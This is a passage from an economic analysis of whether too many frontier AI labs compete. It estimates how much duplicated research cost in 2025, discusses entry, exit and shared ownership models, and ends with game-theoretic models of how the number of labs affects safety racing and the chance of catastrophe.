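Suppose OpenAI, which spent the most, did all the research worth doing in 2025. The $20.1 billion the other four labs spent would then be waste. This figure is an upper limit because it leaves out the chance that one lab succeeds where another fails, and the value of research that only one lab was doing.

How far the true figure falls below the ceiling depends on how much the labs' research overlaps, and the only numerical evidence comes from the followers. For every dollar spent on final training runs, OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other research, Z.ai $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. One explanation is that followers can see what worked for the leaders and skip the experiments needed to find it. If that accounts for the whole difference, Z.ai avoided about 24% of the experimentation that OpenAI needed and MiniMax about 64%. Research is duplicated if a lab could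 have skipped it by knowing its rivals' results. On this reasoning, between 24% and 64% of the other four labs' research duplicated another lab's work, at a cost of $4.8 billion to $12.9 billion.

This extrapolates a long way from three data points. Denain and Wu consider them inconclusive even on whether followers experiment less, and MiniMax's figure would also be about 24% without Hailuo. A follower is trying to match a result that another lab has already achieved, whereas frontier labs often can't copy because nobody has finished the work yet. That would make the overlap among leading labs smaller. But OpenAI also learns from its rivals and would have needed more experiments if it had worked alone, which would make the overlap larger. The true figure could easily lie outside the range.

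### Profit inside the bill

The second bakery in the village lowered total surplus by $130 a day. That calculation treated the whole $200 a day the baker paid for an oven and rent as resources used up. Suppose instead that $50 of it was profit for the oven-maker. That $50 only moves from the baker to the oven-maker, so society loses $150 worth of bricks, labour and floor space, and the loss from the second bakery falls to $80 a day. If the oven-maker's profit were more than $130, the second bakery would be worth having, even though the baker would still pay $200.

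Economists call payment above what a supplier would need to provide something a rent (which has nothing to do with the rent on a building). If R is the rent in a newcomer's fixed cost, the equation for identical products becomes

W′(N) = π(N) + R + N(P − c′)(dq/dN)

Firms enter until profit, π, is zero. There are then too many firms if the rent that suppliers gain from a newcomer is smaller than the margin that its rivals lose, and too few if it is larger. The newcomer ignores both its suppliers' gains and its rivals' losses, but the gains count in favor of entry.

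*Business Stealing + Economic Rent = Insufficient Entry?* (De Pinto, Goerke and Palermo, 2024) surveys the circumstances in which other economists found too little entry despite business stealing among firms with identical products. Most of those results rely on the same mechanism. Firms pay a rent to someone, which lowers their profits and deters entry, but the payment itself doesn't change total surplus. If the rent is high enough, too few firms enter.

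In the Cournot model with a straight-line demand curve, the margin that rivals lose to the last entrant equals N/(N + 1) of its fixed cost. With five firms, the rent would therefore have to exceed 83% of the fixed cost to reverse the theorem. A smaller rent only reduces the excess. In the earlier example, where seven firms enter and three would be best, a rent of 40% of the fixed cost raises the best number to four. The case for entry is a little stronger if suppliers also profit from the chips that serve customers, because entry raises total output and therefore chip sales.

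Labs' suppliers make large profits. In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making what it sold) of 74.8%. Gross margin overstates the rent because Nvidia also has to pay for designing its chips. After research and other running expenses, it kept $77.5 billion, or 67 cents per dollar of sales, up from 63 cents a year earlier.

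Only part of a lab's bill goes to chipmakers, though. Servers account for 60% of the lifetime cost of a large AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If Nvidia's current profit margin applied to the full price of the servers, about 40% of the bill would be rent. This estimate could be too high, because Nvidia doesn't receive the full price of a server, and about half of Anthropic's computing at the end of 2025 probably came from Amazon's cheaper Trainium chips. It could also be too low, because it leaves out the profits of cloud companies and of the firms that make memory, which now accounts for nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

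Cloud profits may be considerable. Smalera (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1* that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. The deal covers the Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. For Colossus 1 alone, this would be about $5.70 an hour per H100 equivalent, compared with a little over $2 an hour for a one-year rental in 2024. The share of Colossus 2 lowers the actual price by an unknown amount, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still be paying a large premium.

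There is a serious objection to deducting any of this. If Nvidia could produce more chips at the same cost but charges a high price, its profit is a transfer. But if factories are already making all the chips they can, a new lab's chips have to come from another user, and society loses whatever that user would have done with them. When chips go to the highest bidder, the next bidder was probably willing to pay almost as much, so nearly the whole price is a real cost to society, even though most of it ends up as Nvidia's profit.

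Chips seemed scarce in 2026. The hourly price of renting one had risen about 30% by May, and Anthropic's $5 billion purchase of short-term computing in the third quarter helped turn the previous quarter's $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). But over a longer period, supply responds to demand. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, presumably to make more chips, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026). The low estimate below therefore deducts 40% for supplier profit, and the high estimate deducts nothing.

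| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Research computing outside OpenAI, 2025 | $20.1 billion | $20.1 billion |
| Share that repeats other labs' work | 24% | 64% |
| Cost of the repeated research | $4.8 billion | $12.9 billion |
| Deduction for supplier profit | 40% | 0% |
| Waste | $2.9 billion | $12.9 billion |

Duplicated research wasted between $3 billion and $13 billion in 2025, or 9% to 42% of what the five labs spent on research computing. Allowing for the uncertainty about Google, Meta and SpaceX widens the range to between $2 billion and $15 billion. If every lab's research spending tripled in 2026, as OpenAI's total computing budget did, the central range would be $9 billion to $39 billion. Even the top of that range is less than 4% of the roughly $1 trillion a year that companies are investing in AI chips and data centres, so duplicated research alone could not make the whole AI boom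 a waste.

These figures exclude salaries. OpenAI spent another $8.6 billion on research in 2025 that didn't go to Microsoft. Some of it went to staff and some probably went to other suppliers of computing. Researchers' pay can also include a rent. When Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered enormous packages to hire leading researchers in 2025, any pay beyond the minimum needed to persuade them was a transfer. The cost to society was the work they would have done elsewhere, which for most of them was probably research at another lab.

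Supplier profits can also create waste. A company that keeps 67 cents of every dollar attracts rivals, and each rival must pay to design a chip before it can sell one. Amazon and Google already have their own AI chips. If several companies design similar chips to win a share of Nvidia's profit, they use up resources much as the estate agents did when they competed for commissions. Some of the money that appears in the table as a harmless transfer may therefore pay for duplicated work among suppliers, although the new chips also help to lower prices.

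### What can be reused

Nobody can recover the computing time counted above. Reuse matters for what society would get back if a lab closed.

Data centres keep much of their value when they change hands. SpaceX rents capacity to both Google and Anthropic. Anthropic alone may pay it up to $15 billion a year, nearly five times the estimate above for SpaceXAI's own research computing in 2025. A chip's owner isn't limited to one lab's models either. Anthropic already runs its models on a mixture of Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips.

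Long computing contracts can hurt a lab's investors more than they hurt society. In November 2026 Anthropic reported commitments of $895.4 billion, almost all of it for computing and related infrastructure. About $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, and roughly $213.8 billion is in agreements that are conditional or that Anthropic can end, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers, unlike Anthropic, can leave at any time. If they left for a rival, Anthropic's shareholders could lose heavily, but the rival would need more chips, so the hardware would stay in use. Society would lose far more if demand fell at every lab at once, because nobody would take the spare capacity.

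Even chips that stay in use lose value as they age. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a chip that was competitive when new loses a little under a quarter of its value within a year because a better one is available. A lab that enters, fails and rents out its data centre after three years would recover much less than it paid.

A superseded model is worth much less, because few customers will pay for it when a better one costs the same, and rivals have no reason to buy it. The lab's findings may still reach others, but it can sell its old experiments only to a buyer who hasn't already done them.

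### What would narrow the range

The overlap between labs' research is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimated waste. Raising the overlap from 24% to 64% multiplies the estimate by 2.7. The choice about supplier profit changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7, and the uncertainty over what the three undisclosed labs spent changes it by a factor of about 1.6.

The most direct evidence would come from the labs' records of their experiments. An auditor with access to several labs' records could sample the questions each lab had tested, count how many another lab had already answered, and report the count without revealing any results. The dates of the experiments would also help, because two labs that ran the same experiment in the same week could not have learned from each other, while a lab that repeated a year-old experiment might have avoided the expense if the result had been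 public.

Financial documents could help with the rest. Denain and Wu hoped that the listings of OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would reveal more about how leading labs divide their computing power. Separate figures for final runs and experiments would show whether OpenAI's 10% in 2024 was typical. If Google and Meta reported their labs' research spending, nobody would have to estimate it from chip counts.

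A merger between two labs would also be informative. If the combined lab kept improving its models at the same pace while spending much less on research than the two had separately, much of their work must have overlapped. A slower pace would be harder to interpret, since mergers disrupt companies in many other ways.

Whether to deduct supplier profit depends on how chip prices change as factories expand. If Nvidia's margin falls sharply once chips are plentiful, much of its current profit comes from scarcity, and the high estimate is more accurate. If the margin stays near 75%, the profit more likely comes from market power, and the deduction is justified. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% next quarter, but that fall is too small to show which explanation is right.

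## How labs enter and leave the frontier

The excess-entry theorem assumes that anyone who expects to make a profit can enter. If something other than low expected profits keeps newcomers out, there may be too few labs even though the existing ones repeat one another's research.

### Who entered in 2025 and 2026

Demirer and colleagues found that the number of developers with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, and the number of models rose from 253 to 651. Entry looks easy by these counts, although 75 of the 85 developers published open-weight models and only 10 sold closed ones. The number selling closed models had not changed since April.

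These are running totals of every developer that ever appeared, so they rise when a developer enters but don't fall when one leaves. No new closed developer appeared for eight months. The open-weight total overstates the number of serious competitors because some developers only modify a model that somebody else trained.

Demirer and colleagues suggest that the closed market is maturing and that newcomers expect diminishing returns. In that case, entry may be free and already complete, as the theorem assumes. Alternatively, outsiders may want to enter but be unable to get the chips and researchers. The counts are consistent with both explanations.

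Little changed among the top labs in 2026, and all five with the largest computing budgets were still competing late in the year. Amazon's Ergo was a prominent arrival, but Amazon was hardly a new developer because it had already sold closed models. SpaceX acquired Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool, which brought it customers without reducing the number of labs. SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). Part of that revenue came from leasing computing power, so the total is a poor measure of demand for Grok.

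Labs can also slow down without leaving. In August the columnist Siegler thought the race had more or less paused, though the labs had made no formal agreement (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026). Anthropic later put off pre-training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). A lab that pauses may spend less on research for a while, but it keeps its customers and its chips.

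### Why a bigger market may not bring more labs

In the village, an oven costs the same however good the bread is. If the village grows, it has room for more ovens. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton called such costs exogenous because firms have to take them as given. He contrasted them with endogenous sunk costs, such as research and advertising, which firms choose to make their products more attractive. In a bigger market, a better product earns more, so every firm spends more on improving it. The extra spending uses up the profit that would have attracted newcomers.

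Sutton tested this on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. In trades with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, larger markets could support many more firms, but where firms advertised heavily, a few kept a large share of sales however big the market became.

In the simplest version of his model, customers spend a fixed total, S, on the product, and N identical firms compete in quantities, as in the Cournot example. Each earns S/N² before fixed costs. If entry costs a fixed amount K, firms enter until S/N² equals K, so a market four times as large has twice as many firms.

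Now suppose each firm chooses its quality, v, and pays F = v^β to reach it. A higher β means that improvements get more expensive faster. Each firm improves its product until the sales it would win from rivals no longer cover the cost, which happens when

βF = 2S(N − 1)²/N³

Free entry also requires that F = S/N². Combining the two gives

β = 2(N − 1)²/N

In this model, the number of firms that enter does not depend on the size of the market. If β is 6.4, a 10% better product costs 84% more to develop, and five firms enter. If the market doubles, there are still five firms, and each spends twice as much.

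The waste can therefore come from a few labs overspending. In this example, the five labs spend a fifth of S on quality. Improving all their products by 1% would benefit customers by 1% of S but cost 1.28% of S. The last dollar each lab spends therefore produces only 78 cents of benefit, because the labs spend partly to win customers from each other. With only three labs, each would spend too little. These figures leave out spillovers, which would make the research more valuable.

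Closing a lab would also save less than its research budget. If one of the five left and nobody replaced it, the other four would each spend about 10% more to compete for its customers. Total spending would fall by 12% instead of 20%.

Sutton's argument applies only where quality wins customers. Demirer and colleagues found that models well below the best available handled at least 90% of tokens. Programmers used models close to the frontier, but people used considerably weaker ones for tasks such as role-play and translation. A market like this can hold many developers of cheap models and only a few labs at the top.

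### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Some economists worry that the market could end up with just one lab. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of supplying a quantity Q, then

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the most capable AI models tend towards natural monopoly. In a later version, *Concentrating Intelligence*, they described fierce competition among the leading labs but still thought economies of scale could concentrate the market in future.

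Goldstein and Salib (2026) replied in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay for the Minnesota Law Review, that training the best model is enormously expensive, but a rival can match it six months later for a fraction of the price. Each further gain in ability requires multiplying the computing power, so even a large lead in spending buys only a modest lead in ability. Better methods also keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of ability.

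The short lag of open-weight models supports Goldstein and Salib on this point, but they probably understate the cost of following. One of the reports they cite gives a training cost of $294,000 for a DeepSeek model. Followers also pay for experiments, which at MiniMax and Z.ai cost several times as much as the final training runs. A company that can match last spring's best model also hasn't necessarily entered the market for this month's. Goldstein and Salib count only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI at the frontier.

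They also reject the idea that the leader's advantage will compound as more users supply more data, which improves its model. Labs now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This depends more on good practice problems than on users' data. If they are right, a newcomer doesn't need a huge user base to catch up, which removes one barrier to entry. It still needs engineers to build the problems and computing power for the practice. A lab can keep spending more on both, which fits Sutton's account of why only a few firms survive.

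A natural monopoly, a market that one firm could supply at the lowest cost, can still attract too many firms. In the Cournot example, seven firms entered such a market because prices stayed above marginal cost. Goldstein and Salib imagine a factory that could make all the ping-pong balls in the world. They argue that firms would have little reason to build a second, wasteful one, because it would start a price war like the one between the Bertrand bakers. Anthropic's high margin over computing costs suggests that AI isn't yet close to the ping-pong case.

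If barriers block entry, the theorem no longer implies that there are too many firms. In the Cournot example, where three firms were best, barriers that stopped entry at two firms would leave one too few. Barriers that stopped it at five would still leave two too many, even though all five made a profit and other firms wanted to enter.

### Paying for entry with future profits

In theory, firms stop entering a market when they can no longer make a profit there, but AI labs have kept spending despite large losses. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026), citing what the company told investors, reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter, up from $10.1 billion the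 quarter before.

Anthropic came much closer to breaking even. Its revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and its operating loss was $567 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares). Excluding share-based pay and charitable charges, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19%. Mowshowitz gave a figure of 11% for the same quarter.

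Investors are paying for later profits. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic is aiming for $1.4 trillion when it lists its shares. If OpenAI's investors want a return of 10% a year and expect no profit for five years, OpenAI would then have to make a profit of about $200 billion a year forever to justify the valuation. That is five times its current annual rate of sales, though it would be less far-fetched if sales kept tripling every year. Free entry in AI therefore depends more on forecasts than on this year's accounts.

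Those forecasts can bring in too many labs even without the bias in the theorem. OpenAI's and Anthropic's investors can't both be right if each group expects its company to win the same customers. OpenAI's forecasts have also been unreliable. According to Landymore, in October it reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Price cuts are another risk. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is less than 4% of its sales, well short of a price war.

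Labs inside larger companies may not need to make a profit on their models. Amazon, for instance, could gain from Ergo if the model brought customers to its data centres, even if revenue from the model never covered the cost of training it. Such a company may enter when a standalone lab would stay out.

### Owners with stakes in more than one lab

An investor loses less from business stealing if it also owns part of the rival that gains the sale. Amazon, for example, has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to invest in Anthropic too. If Amazon owned 15% of Anthropic and took a sale that would have earned Anthropic 80 cents, Amazon would lose 12 cents through its shares.

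In *Free entry in a Cournot market with overlapping ownership*, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) studied what happens when firms share owners before they decide whether to enter. Each firm in their model maximises its own profit plus a fraction, λ, of its rivals' profits. If λ is 0.2, a firm would give up a dollar of its own profit to raise its rivals' profits by more than five dollars.

Shared ownership has opposing effects on entry. A firm that takes its rivals' losses into account has less reason to enter. But such firms also compete less fiercely, and the higher prices attract entrants. The table applies the model to the earlier Cournot example, with a fixed cost of 1/64.

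| Weight on rivals' profits (λ) | Firms that enter | Best number | Price above marginal cost | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.383 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 3 | 0.231 | 0.348 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 2 | 0.364 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 0.464 | 0.345 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.359 |

A small amount of shared ownership brings in an extra firm, but extensive shared ownership keeps most firms out. Society is worse off in both cases because the higher prices cost more than the saving on fixed costs. Vives and Vravosinos also found that too few firms can enter if shared ownership is extensive and each firm's average costs rise as it grows.

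They think shared ownership can help mainly where average costs fall steeply with size, as in drug discovery, where research is expensive. AI labs may be similar. If the fixed cost in the example were about five times as high, two firms would enter without shared owners. Shared ownership with a weight of 0.9 would keep the second firm out and raise total surplus from 0.284 to 0.295.

The model assumes that every firm cares equally about the others, which isn't true of AI labs. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of nonvoting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. A company controlled by the seven co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Amazon's stake therefore gives it a reason to avoid taking business from Anthropic, but Anthropic has little reason to do the same for Amazon.

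Amazon's stake in Anthropic also didn't stop it from releasing Ergo, an open-weight model. Amazon may have expected to take few of Anthropic's customers, since open-weight models seem to compete mostly with one another. Shared ownership probably still weakens business stealing somewhat.

### When demand disappoints

If labs have entered on forecasts that turn out to be wrong, some ought to leave. Wilson (2010), in *Free Exit And Social Inefficiency*, showed that too few do. Firms in his model pay K to enter before they know whether demand will be high or low. Once they find out, each can stay or leave, and a firm that leaves recovers a fraction γ of what it paid. It leaves if that is worth more than the profit from staying. With demand low, the change in total surplus from keeping one more firm is

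π − γK + N(P − c′)(dq/dN)

where π is profit before entry costs. The firm looks only at π − γK. When that reaches zero firms stop leaving, but the business-stealing term is still negative, so society would gain if another left. The bias that brings in too many firms also keeps too many in the market.

In Wilson's example, the price is 8 − Q, where Q is total output, and marginal cost is $2. Each firm paid $3 to enter and can recover $1.50 of that by leaving. If he allows fractions of a firm, 3.90 firms stay and total surplus is $11.40, while the best number, 1.88, would give $13.01. With whole firms, three stay and two would be best.

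The result depends on how much of its fixed cost a firm can recover by closing. If it can recover nothing, closing it only weakens competition. A failed lab can rent out or sell its chips. It also avoids paying to train the next generation of models, a saving that Wilson's model leaves out because its firms produce only once. Both make a lab's exit more valuable to society. But a struggling lab may have a good reason to wait, because demand could pick up. Wilson excluded this possibility to isolate the effect of business stealing.

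Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the railroads could instead let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* also raises the possibility of consolidation after a bust, but suggests that the research behind open-weight models could survive for others to build on.

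Both concerns can be right, depending on how many firms disappear. In Wilson's example, total surplus is $12.38 with the three firms that would stay, $13.00 with two and $12.00 with one. Total surplus therefore rises if one of the three disappears, but falls below its original level if two do.

A bust might also remove the wrong labs, since a lab with a better model could fail before one with richer owners. The firms in Wilson's model are identical, so it doesn't matter which of them leave. But Google, Meta and Amazon can support a lab out of their other businesses, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on investors and their own sales. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, which would cover many quarters like the last one, but it also has long computing contracts to honour.

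Government rescues would keep more labs in the market. Matthew Scherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, opposes them because they would make others absorb the losses from the companies' gamble. Rescues could also lead more labs to enter, because lenders who expected a government to repay them would lend more freely. Wilson (2009), in *Business Stealing And Bankruptcy*, argued that bankruptcy courts can discourage overinvestment by reducing how much newcomers can borrow.

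## How an extra lab changes the risk of harm

The calculations so far have covered only total surplus, W(N). A planner who also counts H(N), the expected harm to outsiders, wants the number of labs that makes W(N) − H(N) as large as possible. For identical products, one more lab changes this total by

π(N) + N(P − c′)(dq/dN) − H′(N)

where H′(N) is the extra expected harm. The newcomer counts only the first term. If harm rises with every entrant, the best number of labs falls or stays the same, while the number that enter doesn't change. If entry reduces harm, the best number may rise.

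Even a small change in expected harm can change the best number of firms, because surplus is nearly flat around its peak. In the Cournot example with a fixed cost of 1/64, three firms were best, but the third added only 1.7% of the potential total surplus. If it also raised expected harm by more than that, two firms would be best. The second firm added 10.8%, so it would take far more harm to justify a monopoly. A fourth firm would lower surplus by only 0.9% of the potential total, so it would be worth having if it reduced expected harm by more than that. These percentages come from an invented market and don't show how many AI labs would be best.

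Expected harm is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the damage. Suppose a disaster would cost ten times the market's potential annual surplus. The third firm would be one too many if it raised the yearly chance of disaster by more than about 0.17 percentage points. Nobody can measure the risk from AI that precisely, so most of the argument is about whether expected harm (H) rises or falls with the number of labs (N).

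An extra lab is one more company that can make a mistake. It may also lead every lab to take less care, or speed up the whole industry and leave less time to learn how to control AI. An extra lab can increase some of these risks while reducing others.

### One more chance of a mistake

Suppose each lab has a 5% chance of releasing a model that does serious harm. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that three labs all avoid a harmful release is 0.95³, which leaves a 14% chance of at least one. With seven labs, the chance of at least one is 30%. But if the labs share blind spots, so that either all of them release a harmful model or none do, the chance stays at 5% however many labs there are.

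How much this difference matters depends on the kind of harm. If a single release can do all the damage, for instance by teaching anyone who asks how to make a weapon, the risk depends on the chance of at least one harmful release. If each release does its own separate damage, the risk depends on the average number of harmful releases, which similarity between labs doesn't change. Seven labs with a 5% chance each will produce 0.35 harmful releases on average, whether or not they fail together.

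Good intentions don't remove the problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered agents who all care only about the common good but judge it imperfectly. Imagine several labs that could each release a model that would do more harm than good. It takes only one to misjudge it. If each lab wrongly favours release with probability p, and their errors are independent, the chance that somebody releases it is

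1 − (1 − p)^N

In one of their examples, the true value of acting is −1, and each agent's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50% with four agents and 70% with seven. Their historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Only one of the many people who could have done this had to go ahead for it to happen.

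The unilateralist's curse depends on how many labs can act, so a small open-weight developer can add as much to it as OpenAI can. It also applies to agreements that any member can spoil. If each lab has a 10% chance of refusing to join an industry-wide pause, the pause fails 27% of the time with three labs and 52% of the time with seven.

A careful lab can correct for the curse without talking to the others, by asking what it would mean if it were the only one in favour and setting itself a higher standard. When Bostrom and colleagues assumed that good and bad initiatives were equally common, the best rule for four agents was to act only if they estimated the value at more than 1, instead of more than zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a later reply on the forum LessWrong, therefore rejects the idea that the curse applies to all agents. But the correction assumes that labs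 want to avoid being the only one to release. A lab that cares about profit may want to release alone, because it would have the market to itself.

Labs that read the same research and run similar tests will also make similar errors, which weakens the curse. Bostrom and colleagues also had a doubt, because mavericks who acted against their peers' judgement seem to have done a lot of good in the past. They suggested that people may remember the successes better than the failures, or that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought the amount of it closer to the right level.

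### Cutting corners to win

The best-known model of labs taking less care is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

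The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 1, the least capable team can match the most capable one by dropping every precaution. If μ is 5, dropping every precaution closes only a fifth of the gap between them.

Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. Each values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

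Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. The cost is that it might have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The gain balances the cost when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

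s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win without cutting corners, so it has less to lose by cutting them.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
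|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they reduce it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners only if the runner-up is close behind, which is more likely when there are more teams.

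AI labs can see one another's benchmark scores and released models, though not what their rivals are still developing, so they are probably closer to the public case, in which more teams always meant more danger. Enmity is harder to estimate. It should be well below 1 for the worst disasters, which could kill a lab's own staff, whereas losing the race would lose the lab its investment. But a lab might prefer a smaller harm that falls on strangers to losing the race.

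The model includes only one race, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, allowed the losers to cause one too. In their model each lab buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of all the labs' performance. Its safety is

s = A X^α p^(−θ)

where X is the computing it spends on safety, p is its performance, and A and α describe how productive safety spending is. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder a better model is to make safe. Here s gives the odds of avoiding a disaster, so 19 means 19 to 1, or 95%. In the main version, the chance that all is well is the product of every lab's chance, just as in the example with 5% risks.

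Jensen and colleagues solved this numerically, mostly for two labs. If θ is high, helping the weaker lab catch up makes a disaster more likely, because closely matched labs spend less on safety to beat each other. Subsidizing one lab's computing so heavily that no other lab can really compete makes a disaster as unlikely as one likes, because that lab can win easily and spend the rest of its resources on safety. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely.

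Labs can't enter or leave in this model, so it offers only indirect evidence about how the number of labs affects risk. It suggests that a newcomer puts little pressure on the leader while it is far behind, but a lot if it draws level. The newcomer itself may take the risks, as the lagging players tended to do in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

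### Less time to learn

Competition could make AI more dangerous even if labs took the same precautions as before, because labs would have less time to learn from those precautions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. A lab that moves faster gets its reward sooner and is more likely to become the market leader, but safety knowledge has less time to build up, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have.

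Suppose that one more month of delay would lower the total hazard by V. (A hazard of 0.01 is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe.) If the labs decided together, they would accept the delay whenever V was greater than r, the monthly discount rate. A lab deciding alone accepts it only if V is greater than

Nr + κ(N − 1)m

where m is the share of the industry's value that goes to the market leader, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds. The first term is Nr because the lab counts only its own share, 1/N, of the hazard that its speed adds. The second term is business stealing. A head start takes part of the other labs' chance of leading the market, although one of them would have led it anyway. So the force that draws too many firms into a market can also make each of them go faster.

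Gan chose illustrative values for these quantities and obtained the following results.

| | Value of V needed to accept a month's delay | Share of computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs deciding together | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
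| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan took the 75% assumption from a published scenario and set κ so that three labs would choose to spend half their computing on research. The other rows show how the outcome changes from that starting point. In a milder version, with a 25% chance of catastrophe when three labs race, the chance falls by 21 percentage points instead of 69 if the labs decide together.

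The table is also based on the assumption that the industry's total hazard at any given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard, labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs. He also assumed that each new lab brings its own computing power. As he notes, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) found that splitting a fixed amount of resources among more labs also shifts those resources towards speed.

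All of this depends on whether waiting makes AI safer. In Gan's model it does, because safety research accumulates month by month. If researchers learned nothing useful, delay would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, and labs would have no reason to slow down even if they decided together. Gan also leaves out what customers gain from having better AI sooner.

Better safety research may reduce risk less than expected because labs respond by going faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their old speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. In GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, which presents another model of this kind, Robert Trager and four co-authors ask whether a safety breakthrough would always make AI systems safer.

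*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that share the risk of a disaster. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, and equally safe firms can't sustain a permanent joint slowdown. Gan reports that a high enough risk rules out endless racing in this model. Firms may therefore find it hardest to cooperate while the risk still looks small.

In theory, labs would have no reason to race if they all published every finding immediately, because none could get ahead. Gan calculates that they would then slow to the pace they would choose together. Open-weight releases fall far short of this, because they arrive late and labs keep most of their research private. They also give more people the means to misuse a model, so they could weaken the race but raise the chance of a mistake.

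### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival

A lab with a finished model has to decide how long to test it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study this decision in *AI Safety and Competition*, using a model with two firms and two periods. Each firm's technology is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns a monopolist 1 in each period. An unsafe product costs the firm L in liability and may do much more damage to everyone else.

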